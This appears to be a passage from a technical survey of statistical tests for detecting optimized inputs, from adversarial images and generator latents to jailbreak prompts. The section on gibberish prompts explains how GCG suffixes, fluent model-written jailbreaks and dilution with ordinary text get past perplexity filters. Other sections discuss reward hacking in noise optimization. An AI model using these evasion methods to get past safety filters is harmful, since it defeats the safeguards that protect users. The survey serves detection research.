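Photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in color, texture, sharpness and subject, and a test needs to detect only one of these differences. An optimizer changes whatever raises its score and may leave the rest unchanged. Nobody chose the house numbers to exploit a model, so a high AUROC on them doesn't estimate a test's power against someone searching for an exploit. A test with a low AUROC may still detect optimized samples, because a strong search can push a sample much further from the ordinary range than any photograph would be.

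These benchmarks also don't measure how many nats of optimization a test can detect, because nobody knows the KL divergence between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, which may be infinite.

Artificially damaged photographs are somewhat closer to attacks, since an attacker often starts from an ordinary image and alters it. Bomatter and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage. On single images, the typicality test had an AUROC of 1.00 for random noise, but 0.48 for artificial fog, 0.46 for elastic distortion and 0.44 for JPEG compression. SITN had an AUROC of 0.97 for JPEG compression and 0.60 for changes in contrast. Even without an optimizer, the results depended more on the kind of damage than on the choice of test, and an attacker can choose how to alter the image.

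## Experiments with optimized images and prompts

Researchers first obtained optimized inputs in large numbers by attacking image classifiers. In the experiments below, the attacker is a fixed optimizer that tries to make a classifier mislabel a picture. Several of the detectors tested later failed against optimizers that took the detector into account, so these results show how well the tests work when nobody is trying to evade them.

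A test could succeed because it detects something that every successful attack has to do, or because it detects a by-product of one search method that another method with the same goal wouldn't produce. Comparing attacks helps to distinguish these explanations, because the attacks share a goal but differ in method.

### How attackers change a picture

Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every value by the same amount, often 8 levels, choosing for each the direction that should increase the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps, keeping the total change to each value within the same limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack search for the smallest change that alters the label. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach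 (JSMA) changes only a few influential pixels.

### Testing batches of images

The first statistical tests compared a batch of suspicious images with a batch of ordinary ones. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that rates how similar two images are. If $x$ and $x'$ are ordinary images and $y$ and $y'$ are suspicious ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

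When both batches come from the same distribution, two images from one batch are on average as similar as two images from different batches, so the discrepancy is zero. To set the threshold, the tester can pool the batches, split the pool at random many times, and compute the discrepancy for each split. Flagging the original batches only when their discrepancy is larger than those of 95% of the random splits gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, even if the tester knows neither distribution.

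In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied an MMD test to the raw pixels of MNIST digits. They ran each test 200 times and counted an attack as detected only if the test flagged all 200 batches. Detection took batches of 50 images for a strong version of FGSM, which moved each pixel by more than a quarter of its range, and 100 images for JSMA, which changed about 20 of the 784 pixels. An attack on a decision tree classifier could succeed by changing about one pixel, and the test failed to detect it even with batches of 500 images.

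They also measured the discrepancy for digits that nobody had optimized. New, unaltered digits scored 0.11 against the training set, compared with 0.14 for JSMA digits and 0.60 for strong FGSM digits. Mirrored digits scored 0.31 and blurred digits 1.02, so an operator using this measure would find a blurry scan more suspicious than any of the attacks.

Later in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported that the test failed on CIFAR-10 photographs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure with six attacks and gave three reasons for it.

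One was the choice of kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels depends only on the distance between two images, and an attack barely changes that distance. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are roughly 20 units apart, and an FGSM change of 8 levels has a length of 1.7. If the change is unrelated to the difference between the photographs, it raises their squared distance by less than 1%. Earlier testers had also not tuned the kernel's width, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

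The third reason is that random splitting assumes the images are independent, and its guarantee of a 5% false positive rate fails when they are not. An attacker may make many altered copies of one photograph, and these resemble one another more than independent draws do. Gao and colleagues replaced random splitting with a resampling method that allows for dependence.

Their own test compares images by their features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. In batches of 500, it had more power against every attack than the other valid tests they tried. It also worked when the features came from a different classifier than the one under attack, so at least part of the trace is not specific to one network. But the tester first tunes the kernel on 500 suspicious images and then tests others from the same source. This tuning fits the test to a particular attack, an advantage that an omnibus test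 on a single batch doesn't have.

### Smaller batches in 2026

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that this feature-based test is weak on small batches. They proposed comparing how spread out the features are. With a Gaussian kernel $\ell$, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so their measure of spread reduces to

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(y), f(y'))]$$

where $f(y)$ is the feature vector of an image. The test statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the suspicious batch and that of an ordinary one, which makes the test two-sided. A second test adds random noise to each image many times and measures how the features vary in response. Zhou and colleagues expect altered images to be less stable, because attackers tend to leave them near a boundary between two labels.

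The table gives the share of batches flagged at a 5% false-positive rate. The attack was PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 4 levels.

| Test | 10 altered images | 20 altered | 50 altered | 20 altered, 30 ordinary | 10 altered, 40 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on classifier features | 29% | 49% | 83% | 20% | 5% |
| MMD with several learned kernels | 75% | 98% | 100% | 27% | 7% |
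| Response to noise | 49% | 83% | 100% | 14% | 7% |
| Spread | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% |
| Spread and response to noise combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

The spread test is simple but improves greatly on the MMD tests, which mainly compare the centers of two groups of features. This attack changes the spread far more than the center. Adding the second statistic made detection worse in diluted batches, where the combined test detected 35% and the spread test alone detected 78%. A combined test has to allow for random variation in both statistics, which reduces its power when only one of them helps much with detection.

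The 5% guarantee covers only ordinary batches that resemble the reference images. Zhou and colleagues warn that a harmless shift in the data could also trigger the test. In the one harmless shift they examined, the statistics still separated harmless batches from altered ones. A batch of ordinary pictures of a single subject would be an obvious case to check, since their features should be unusually close together.

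### The likelihood of a single image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested images one at a time. They trained a PixelCNN on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and ranked a new image's likelihood among those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images are no more likely than the new one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

A low p-value means that almost all training images have a higher likelihood. Photographs altered by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

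The experiment included random noise as a baseline, moving each pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8. The classifier was right on 92% of clean photographs and 87% of noisy ones. Its accuracy fell to 15% under FGSM, 6% under DeepFool, and 0% under BIM and CW. Yet the test worked especially well on random noise, FGSM and BIM, and gave a weaker signal for DeepFool and CW. The p-values therefore correlate more closely with the size of the change than with the drop in accuracy.

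Random noise is easy to detect because it has high entropy. The noise takes one of 17 equally likely values at each position, so its entropy is $\log_2 17 = 4.09$ bits per value. Adding it to a photograph produces an image with at least that much entropy, apart from a small loss where values reach the limits of black or white. No model can encode such images in fewer bits on average than their entropy. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needed only 3.46 bits per value for clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

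Images of house numbers get a likelihood that is too high rather than too low, so this one-sided test would pass them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model is sensitive mainly to changes that lower the likelihood. A plain picture starts out with a high likelihood, so an attack could lower it to an ordinary value, and then even a two-sided test would miss the attack.

### Mahalanobis distance and attack type

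Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted Gaussians to a classifier's activations at several layers, one per label, with a shared covariance at each layer. At each layer, they measured the Mahalanobis distance from an image's activations to the nearest Gaussian. Before the final measurement, they changed each image slightly to reduce this distance, which separated ordinary and abnormal images better. The final score is a weighted sum over layers.

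They chose the weights by training on both ordinary and attacked images, so the detector learned from examples of attacks, which a pure typicality test doesn't use. In one set of experiments, it was trained and tested on the same attack. In another, FGSM was the only attack used in training. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
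|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | the same attack | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FGSM | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | FGSM | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Feature density and confidence | FGSM | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

FGSM and DeepFool are both attacks meant to produce a wrong label. If the scores of ordinary and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false-positive rate the detector trained on FGSM would catch about 99% of FGSM images but only 11% of DeepFool images.

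The 0.16 in the last row comes from a detector that combines the density of an image's features with the classifier's confidence in its label. After training on FGSM, it usually rated BIM images as more ordinary than real images. On another network, DenseNet, its AUROC was 0.03 after training on FGSM and 0.97 after training on BIM, so the two attacks must push these measurements in opposite directions. This is probably because BIM keeps increasing the error after the label has changed, which moves the image deep into the wrong class, where density and confidence are both high. FGSM takes one large step and tends to land between classes. A detector trained to associate attacks with low density therefore fails on BIM in the same way that a one-sided likelihood test fails on house numbers.

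Gao and colleagues also tried features based on Mahalanobis distance in an MMD test. They rejected the method because it flagged far more than 5% of ordinary batches, which they attributed to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation.

A more recent experiment by the research group EleutherAI used the plain Mahalanobis distance with no training on attacks. In a standard image classifier, it detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would detect only 13% of adversarial images at a 1% false-positive rate. In a classifier trained to resist attacks, the distance did no better than chance. A second method, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, did slightly better than chance there. EleutherAI did not test how robust the detectors themselves were to attack.

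A resistant network's output changes little under small perturbations, so its activations probably move less too, which leaves a smaller change for the distance to measure. An attack that barely moves the activations may also fail to change the label, in which case missing it does little harm. But the result suggests that in ordinary classifiers the distance partly detects their fragility, which developers are trying to remove.

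### Diffusion models as detectors

A diffusion model learns the score of noisy images, which is the gradient of their log-density, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, at noise level $t$. The score points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. For a standard Gaussian vector $z$, the score is $-z$, so testing the length of the score is the same as the norm test on starting noise.

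*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the length of the score at a single noise level can't fully separate natural images from adversarial ones, because it depends so strongly on the noise level. In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues introduced the expected perturbation score, which averages the score over many noise levels. Their detector can test one image at a time, using MMD to compare its average with those of ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues write that the detector doesn't need to be tailored to particular classifiers and attacks, but that it is vulnerable to informed attackers who use diffusion models themselves.

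*DiffDefense* (2023) reconstructs an image with a diffusion model and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. Its AUROC was between 0.99 and 1 for FGSM, two versions of PGD, a standard suite of strong attacks called AutoAttack, and an attack that only queries the classifier. The diffusion reconstruction score that Kamkari and colleagues tried on house numbers did less well. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, but it suggests that these methods are more sensitive to fine noise than to a change in what the image shows.

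An attacker can avoid fine noise by using a generative model to produce a natural-looking picture that the classifier gets wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that even well-trained detectors have trouble detecting adversarial images made by diffusion models and by generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

### Whether a wrong label requires an unusual image

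An attack on a classifier arguably must leave some trace. The classifier computes its label from the features in its last layers, so an attack that changes the label must change those features. Experiments support this, since Gao and colleagues detected attacks on one network using features from another.

But the features only have to move to a region that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and ordinary images with that label are already there. An altered image of a cat would pass a test on the last layer if its features were in the middle of those of dogs. The combination of a cat's pixels with a dog's features would still be unusual, but a tester needs measurements from several layers to detect it. Lee and colleagues did find that tests on earlier layers often detected DeepFool images better than tests on the last one.

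Song and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that the trace and the harm are connected. They cleaned images by replacing each pixel value with the most probable one within 16 levels. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 78% on CW images, from 6% to 80% on DeepFool images, and from 0% to 46% on BIM images, but lowered it from 92% to 85% on clean photographs. Making an image more probable therefore often undid the attack. However, the cleaning could change each value by twice as much as the attack had, and almost any change of that size might undo a CW or DeepFool attack, which moves an image only just past the classifier's decision boundary. The smaller recovery for BIM images, which lie well past the boundary, is consistent with this explanation.

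The image results mostly reflect how much each attack changes the image. FGSM, BIM and PGD increase the error as much as they can within a fixed limit. Their objective doesn't reward smaller changes, so they usually make a far larger change than the wrong label requires, and the likelihood and distance tests detect this excess best. The signal is weaker when the attack searches for the smallest change, and a test on raw pixels detects nothing when the attack changes a single pixel. The spread test of Zhou and colleagues is the strongest counterexample, because it measures features close to the label. They report near-perfect detection of five attacks, including CW, in batches of 50 when the limit is at least 6 levels.

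### Gibberish in prompts

Attacks on chatbots allow a cleaner comparison between search methods. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request. The search uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries several hundred single-token swaps, keeps the best and repeats. It scores each string by how probable it makes a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", regardless of whether the string makes sense.

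The result is nearly always gibberish because ordinary text makes up a tiny fraction of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, its typical set contains about $20^{20}$ of them, or one in $10^{64}$. A search with no preference for readable strings will almost certainly end outside that set. But $20^{20}$ is about $10^{26}$, so readable attacks could be numerous even if they make up a very small fraction of readable strings.

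A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if its perplexity under some language model is too high. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas (2023) measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that nearly 90% of prompts with GCG-style suffixes scored above 1,000. They also tested a wide range of ordinary prompts and concluded that false positives were a serious problem for a simple perplexity limit. A small classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length largely solved this problem on their data. Its training data included attacked prompts, so, like the detector of Lee and colleagues, it was not a pure typicality test.

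Neel Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's limit at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore passed all of those requests, which shows that it does not detect harm. It caught every GCG prompt they tried, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary user instructions from a separate set, a false-positive rate that would annoy most users.

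### Diluting the suffix

Perplexity is the exponential of an average over tokens, so ordinary text can hide a strange passage. Suppose a share $s$ of a prompt's tokens has perplexity $a$ and the rest has perplexity $b$. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of

$$a^{s}\, b^{1-s}$$

For example, if a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20, the overall perplexity is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 20} \approx 316$, and a limit of 100 would catch it. If the suffix follows 2,000 ordinary tokens, also with a perplexity of 20, it makes up only $20/2{,}020$ of the tokens and the overall perplexity is about 21. An attacker would need about 50 such ordinary tokens to get below the limit of 100.

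Lowering the limit doesn't help with the long prompt. If the information content of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens are independent, the average over 2,020 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.067 nats across ordinary prompts. The suffix raises the average by only 0.055 nats. Averages for real prompts vary much more, because the prompts differ in subject and style.

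Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any short stretch exceeds the limit. In a window that covers exactly the 20 strange tokens, the average is 5.5 nats above normal. Under the same assumptions, its standard deviation is 0.67 nats, so the suffix is about 8 standard deviations above normal, regardless of how much ordinary text surrounds it.

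However, every window is another chance for a false alarm. A prompt of 2,020 tokens contains 101 windows of 20 tokens. If an ordinary window has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the limit, and the windows are independent, about 10% of such prompts will trigger the filter. Long prompts are also more likely to include computer code, web addresses or lists of names, any of which can have a high perplexity for harmless reasons.

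### Prompts that read fluently

GCG searches over individual tokens, but an attacker can also search over whole sentences. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Patrick Chao and colleagues (2023) had one language model write a prompt, read the target's reply and its score, and revise the prompt. The method often succeeded within twenty attempts. The score measures only whether the target complied, with no penalty for high perplexity, so this is a fixed optimizer. The prompts are readable because a language model wrote them.

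Attack prompts written by a language model are hard for a perplexity filter to detect. A language model's own text is typical under that model, so if the filter uses a similar one, the first drafts are already in the filter's typical set. Choosing the best of twenty independent drafts does little to push the prompt out of that set, since the best-of-n formula limits the KL divergence to at most 2.05 nats. Revising after each reply can increase the divergence, but the procedure doesn't favor strange text.

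Newer models have made this kind of search easier. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to persuade nine other models to answer harmful requests over several turns of conversation. Across all combinations of attacker and target, the attackers succeeded on 97% of the requests. They used ordinary persuasive language, with nothing obvious for a perplexity filter to flag. Alon and Kamfonas had already found this weakness with human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of normal prompts.

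The evidence on prompts is therefore clearer than the evidence on images. GCG and the conversational attacks have the same goal, but the perplexity filter catches nearly all GCG prompts and has little basis for flagging the conversational ones. The filter detects prompts found by searching through strings of tokens without regard for readability, so it is useful as long as attackers search that way.

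## Experiments with optimized latents of image generators

An image generator's starting noise has a known distribution, so a tester can draw as many ordinary samples as needed, compute any statistic on them and set the false-positive rate exactly. If a test misses an optimized latent, the cause is the choice of statistic and not a badly learned reference distribution.

In noise optimization, someone freezes the generator and adjusts only its noise. If $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from noise $z$ for some prompt, and $r$ is a reward, each step is

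$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, r(G(z))$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Tang and colleagues compared this search with best-of-n on the aesthetic score, the output of a network trained to predict how attractive people find a picture. Ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5 averaged 5.37. Ten minutes of best-of-n, enough for about 300 pictures, raised the score to 6.53, while five minutes of gradient ascent raised it to 8.59. Choosing among 300 pictures amounts to at most 4.7 nats of divergence. Gradient ascent has no such limit.

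### The Direct Noise Optimization indicator

Tang and colleagues call their method Direct Noise Optimization and built a typicality indicator for it. With 50 sampling steps, they optimize about 820,000 numbers per picture. They cut these numbers into $m$ short vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of length $k$, and measure how far the mean and covariance of the short vectors stray from their expected values:

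$$M_1 = \left\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\right\|, \qquad M_2 = \left\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i z_i^\top - I_k\right\|$$

Here $I_k$ is the identity matrix, the covariance of standard Gaussian vectors. Two concentration inequalities then give upper bounds on the chance that ordinary noise would stray this far. For $k = 2$, the default, they are

$$p_1 = \min\left\{2e^{-mM_1^2/4},\,1\right\}$$

$$p_2 = \min\left\{2\exp\left(-\frac m2\left[\max\left(\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{2/m},\;0\right)\right]^2\right),\,1\right\}$$

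The paper prints "max" instead of the outer "min" in both formulas. This must be a misprint, since with "max" the bounds would never fall below 1.

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any order, so they repeat the calculation on 100 random permutations $\Pi_j$ of the numbers and keep the smallest result:

$$P(z) = \min_{j}\,\min\left\{p_1(M_1(\Pi_j z)),\;p_2(M_2(\Pi_j z))\right\}$$

$P(z)$ is not a p-value. If the 100 results were exact p-values and independent, their minimum would be below 0.01 for 63% of ordinary samples. But the bounds are loose, so such low values are much rarer. For $k = 2$, the true chance that the mean of ordinary noise is at least $M_1$ from zero is $e^{-mM_1^2/2}$, or $(p_1/2)^2$ when $p_1$ is below 1. A single $p_1$ therefore falls below 0.01 once in 40,000 draws, and the minimum over 100 permutations falls below it at most 0.25% of the time. The covariance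 bound is even looser and adds almost nothing to this rate.

So the two errors roughly cancel, but only for this $k$ and this number of permutations. A tester can avoid the problem by computing $P(z)$ for several thousand ordinary noise vectors and setting the threshold from the results.

### What shuffling removes

Unlike ordinary noise, optimized noise may have a pattern in the order of its numbers, which a random permutation destroys. The distribution of $P(z)$ over random permutations depends only on which numbers $z$ contains. Since $P(z)$ uses only means and covariances, this distribution in practice depends on the overall mean and variance of the numbers.

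Suppose a tester looks only at the 16,384 numbers of starting noise and flags any vector with $P(z)$ below 0.01. If an optimizer adds the same amount to every number, this test catches half of the optimized vectors when the shift has a length of about 3.7, whereas the norm test needs a length of 23. For shifts that leave the overall mean unchanged, the $P(z)$ test needs a length of about 34, so the norm test is better.

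Tang and colleagues also tried two artificial vectors. The all-zero vector gave a picture with nothing recognizable in it and a $P(z)$ near zero, as the covariance formula predicts. A vector made of four copies of one block of noise gave a poor picture and also a low $P(z)$. This low value is surprising, because after a thorough shuffle only one or two of the thousands of pairs should contain two copies of the same number. Repeating a block doubles the usual deviation of the overall mean and variance, so some repeated vectors will get a low value, but most should not.

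### Brightness and learned rewards

In the main experiment, the reward conflicted with the prompt. Tang and colleagues asked for black animals while rewarding brightness, and for white animals while rewarding darkness, using 1,000 random starting points. Both $P(z)$ and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell during optimization. In the run that turned a black duck white, $P(z)$ was close to zero after about 20 steps, when the duck looked blue.

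They then optimized the aesthetic score, HPS and PickScore, three reward networks trained on human judgments of pictures. This time $P(z)$ fell much more slowly. They suggest that the aesthetic score penalizes pictures unlike the model's usual output, so the search gains less by leaving the typical set.

The choice of statistic may also explain part of the difference. $P(z)$ is most sensitive to the overall mean of the noise, and in Stable Diffusion the mean of the starting noise strongly affects the picture's brightness. The brightness experiment therefore suited $P(z)$ unusually well. A search for attractive pictures could move the noise just as far in other directions with little effect on $P(z)$.

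Adding the logarithms of $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the reward as a penalty slowed the search slightly but kept the pictures closer to the prompt. When two pictures were about equally bright or dark, the one made with the penalty was more likely to show the animal in the requested color. When the reward was the aesthetic score, the penalty also stopped HPS and PickScore from falling. These results are better evidence than the falling curves that atypical noise contributes to bad pictures, because any search that steadily lowered both $P(z)$ and the CLIP score would produce such curves, even if neither affected the other. But averages over many runs don't show how many individual samples a limit on $P(z)$ would flag.

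### Hacked pictures from regularized noise

*MIRA* reports that reward hacking continues despite this penalty. With the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic score as the reward, Direct Noise Optimization produced a high-scoring picture that did not show a fly. With darkness as the reward, it produced an almost black picture without the white cat mentioned in the prompt.

To measure the drift, the researchers compared optimized pictures with 900 ordinary ones, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts, using a version of the maximum mean discrepancy computed on CLIP features. The distance was 0.281 for Direct Noise Optimization and 0.063 for their own method, which penalizes changes in the distribution of pictures. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred the new method's pictures in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion v1.5, but only 56% on the larger model SDXL. The new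 method also reaches lower rewards, so some of its smaller drift probably comes from weaker optimization.

*MIRA* explains the failure with the proposition that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of pictures. This is true, but closeness to the starting noise is different from typicality. Two independent noise vectors for Stable Diffusion are both typical, yet they are about 181 units apart. Multiplying one by 1.03 moves it less than 4 units but makes its norm more than five standard deviations too large. Tang and colleagues' penalty doesn't limit the distance from the starting noise, so the proposition doesn't explain why the penalty fails.

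A better explanation is that the penalty covers too few properties of the noise. All the noise together determines the picture, so if ordinary sampling yields a certain kind of picture once in a billion attempts, the noise vectors that produce it make up one billionth of the reference distribution. A strange picture therefore always comes from a rare set of noise vectors, but the vectors in that set may have ordinary means and covariances. Because the picture is a function of the noise, a tester can use it as another statistic.

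The penalty in *MIRA* is a statistic of this kind. It adds up, over the steps of the sampler, how much shorter the model's scores have become:

$$\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\right)$$

Here $s$ is the score, or log-density gradient, $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance at step $t$, and $z_0$ is the noise before optimization. The sum grew steadily during Direct Noise Optimization, so the scores were getting shorter. The sum has two weaknesses as a typicality test. It is one-sided, and an operator who receives a finished latent won't know $z_0$.

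### Noise that fools a detector of generated images

Unlike brightness, some rewards can rise without any visible change to the picture. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that tell photographs from generated images. They kept the prompt and Stable Diffusion v1.4 fixed and adjusted the starting noise until the classifier labeled the picture a photograph. They collected six successful attacks for each of 1,000 prompts. The average CLIP score was 28.05 before optimization and 28.18 after, so the pictures matched their prompts as well as before.

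For the prompt "a photo of a cat", Zhou and colleagues ran the search from 200 random starting points, and 164 of the runs succeeded within 50 steps. They plotted the 200 original and 164 optimized vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions and tries to keep close neighbors together. The optimized vectors were scattered among the original ones. They concluded that the attacks need only small changes and don't lead to one special region of the latent space.

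The plot is weak evidence of whether a test could detect the optimized vectors. Even if the search had moved each vector by 23 units, far enough for the norm test to flag half of them, each would still be much closer to its own starting point than to any other, since unrelated vectors are about 181 units apart. t-SNE would probably put each vector beside its starting point, and the plot would show the same mixture.

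A test on all the vectors together could also detect shifts far too small to see in such a plot. If the searches moved all 164 vectors in the same direction, a test on the norm of their average would have a 50% chance of detecting a shift of only 1.8 units. A shared shift is plausible because every search used the same prompt and classifier.

The latents may nevertheless have stayed typical. Each step moved the latent by a thousandth of the gradient's length, so covering 23 units in 50 steps would require an average gradient length of at least 460. Retraining the classifier on the successful attacks reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 25% in a test on 100 prompts and raised the average number of steps from 44 to 161. A longer search probably moves the latent further, in which case a more robust classifier would also make typicality tests more useful.

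In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (November 2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues used noise optimization on models from which developers had tried to erase a concept, such as nudity. They searched for starting noise that brought the concept back, then trained the models to suppress it when starting from that noise. Across five erasure methods, this training reduced the number of explicit pictures generated from random noise by 18% to 90%.

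Their results also show why a typicality test would help little against someone looking for such noise. Before the extra training, ordinary random noise already produced explicit pictures in 7% to 20% of attempts, depending on the erasure method. At a rate of 20%, an attacker who tries ten random starting points has an 89% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag the chosen noise at most 9.6% of the time, by the ceiling for best-of-n. However, the attacker needs direct control of the noise, which services that accept only prompts usually don't offer.

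### Penalties on the norm and the spectrum

Most researchers who optimize noise want good pictures and use typicality as a penalty. The effects of these penalties are indirect evidence about typicality tests. If penalizing a statistic improves the pictures at the same reward, the unpenalized search was probably pushing that statistic out of its usual range, where a test could have detected it.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, worked with generators that need only one denoising step, which cut the optimization time from at least 10 minutes per picture in earlier methods to between 20 and 50 seconds. They added to the reward the logarithm of the norm's probability density, apart from a constant:

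$$K(z) = (d-1)\log\|z\| - \tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

$K$ is largest at a norm of $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the penalty discourages norms both above and below that value. Its gradient is radial, so it doesn't discourage movement along the shell. Eyring and colleagues also limited the search to 50 steps, clipped large gradients and combined several learned rewards so that a flaw in any one reward would matter less.

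Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, showed that a norm penalty can leave a spatial pattern in place. They started the one-step generator FLUX from a checkerboard instead of noise and tried several penalties, one at a time, to push the pattern toward Gaussian noise. After 10,000 steps, the checkerboard remained clearly visible with penalties on the norm, on the mean and variance, or on the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. All three depend only on which values occur, not on where they are. A checkerboard of 1s and −1s has the correct norm, mean and variance, but on a 64 × 64 grid all its power is at a single frequency, where it is 4,096 times the average.

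Their own penalty uses the power spectrum. For Gaussian noise, the Fourier coefficients $\hat x_k$ have independent random magnitudes, apart from a built-in symmetry, and the scaled magnitude $|\hat x_k|/\sqrt d$ has expected value $\sqrt\pi/2 \approx 0.886$. The penalty takes random groups of 16 frequencies and pushes the average scaled magnitude of each group toward 0.875, close to the expected value. They first considered pushing each magnitude toward its most likely value, but this makes the spectrum too even, since the magnitudes in real noise vary from one frequency to the next.

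They then optimized the aesthetic score for 500 steps. Without a penalty, HPS and ImageReward, two learned rewards not used in the search, fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose. The spectral penalty gave the highest aesthetic score, and higher scores on both other rewards than the norm penalty of Eyring and colleagues or the covariance penalty of Tang and colleagues.

Hwang and colleagues warn that a low value of their penalty does not guarantee that a vector is Gaussian. One reason is that they also shuffle the numbers at random before computing the spectrum. The average penalty over all shuffles is therefore the same for a checkerboard as for the same 1s and −1s in random order. The optimization probably still removes the pattern, because each shuffle pushes the numbers in different directions and gradually scrambles them. A tester who only measures the spectrum does not change the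 numbers, and so has to compute it in the original order to detect the pattern.

Hwang and Sung's later paper, *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026), replaces the penalty with a constraint on each step. It makes the reward gradient itself resemble Gaussian noise by fixing two norms in every block of 16 frequencies. For a latent the size of FLUX's (65,536 numbers), this gives 4,096 constraints. The method reached a similar aesthetic score in 30% of the time that their earlier penalty took, while maintaining the rewards that the search did not use.

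The constraints apply to the search steps, so the optimized latent may still be atypical. If the search adds a noise-like vector that is unrelated to the original noise and 30% as long, the latent's norm in Stable Diffusion's space rises to 133.6, eight standard deviations above the mean. A latent that met the constraints exactly would also be atypical, because every block would have a squared norm of exactly 16, while the squared norms of blocks in random noise average 16 with a standard deviation of 4.

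Other work from 2026 also considers properties of the noise besides its norm. *NoiseTilt* (2026) processes the reward signal at each denoising step so that it has Gaussian statistics and no correlation between neighboring positions, then adds it to the fresh noise. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimized noise to make a model's pictures more varied and found that most of the change was in the lowest third of the frequencies.

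That finding alone helps a tester only a little. A test of total power in just those frequencies uses a third as many numbers, which lowers the detectable shift by a factor of $3^{1/4}$, from 23 to about 18. Knowing that the shift is concentrated in a few coordinates helps much more. For example, the average of each of the four channels in Stable Diffusion's noise reflects only the zero frequency. A test of those four averages would have a 50% chance of catching a shift of 3.6 that changes only them.

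### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Before diffusion models became common, much of the research on optimized latents used StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018 and that is best known for realistic faces. StyleGAN starts from a vector of 512 Gaussian numbers and rescales it to a fixed norm. The original norm has no effect on the picture, so changing it can't help an optimizer. A small network then turns the rescaled vector into a code of 512 numbers that controls every layer of the generator. The distribution of these codes has no simple formula, but a tester can generate as many ordinary codes as needed.

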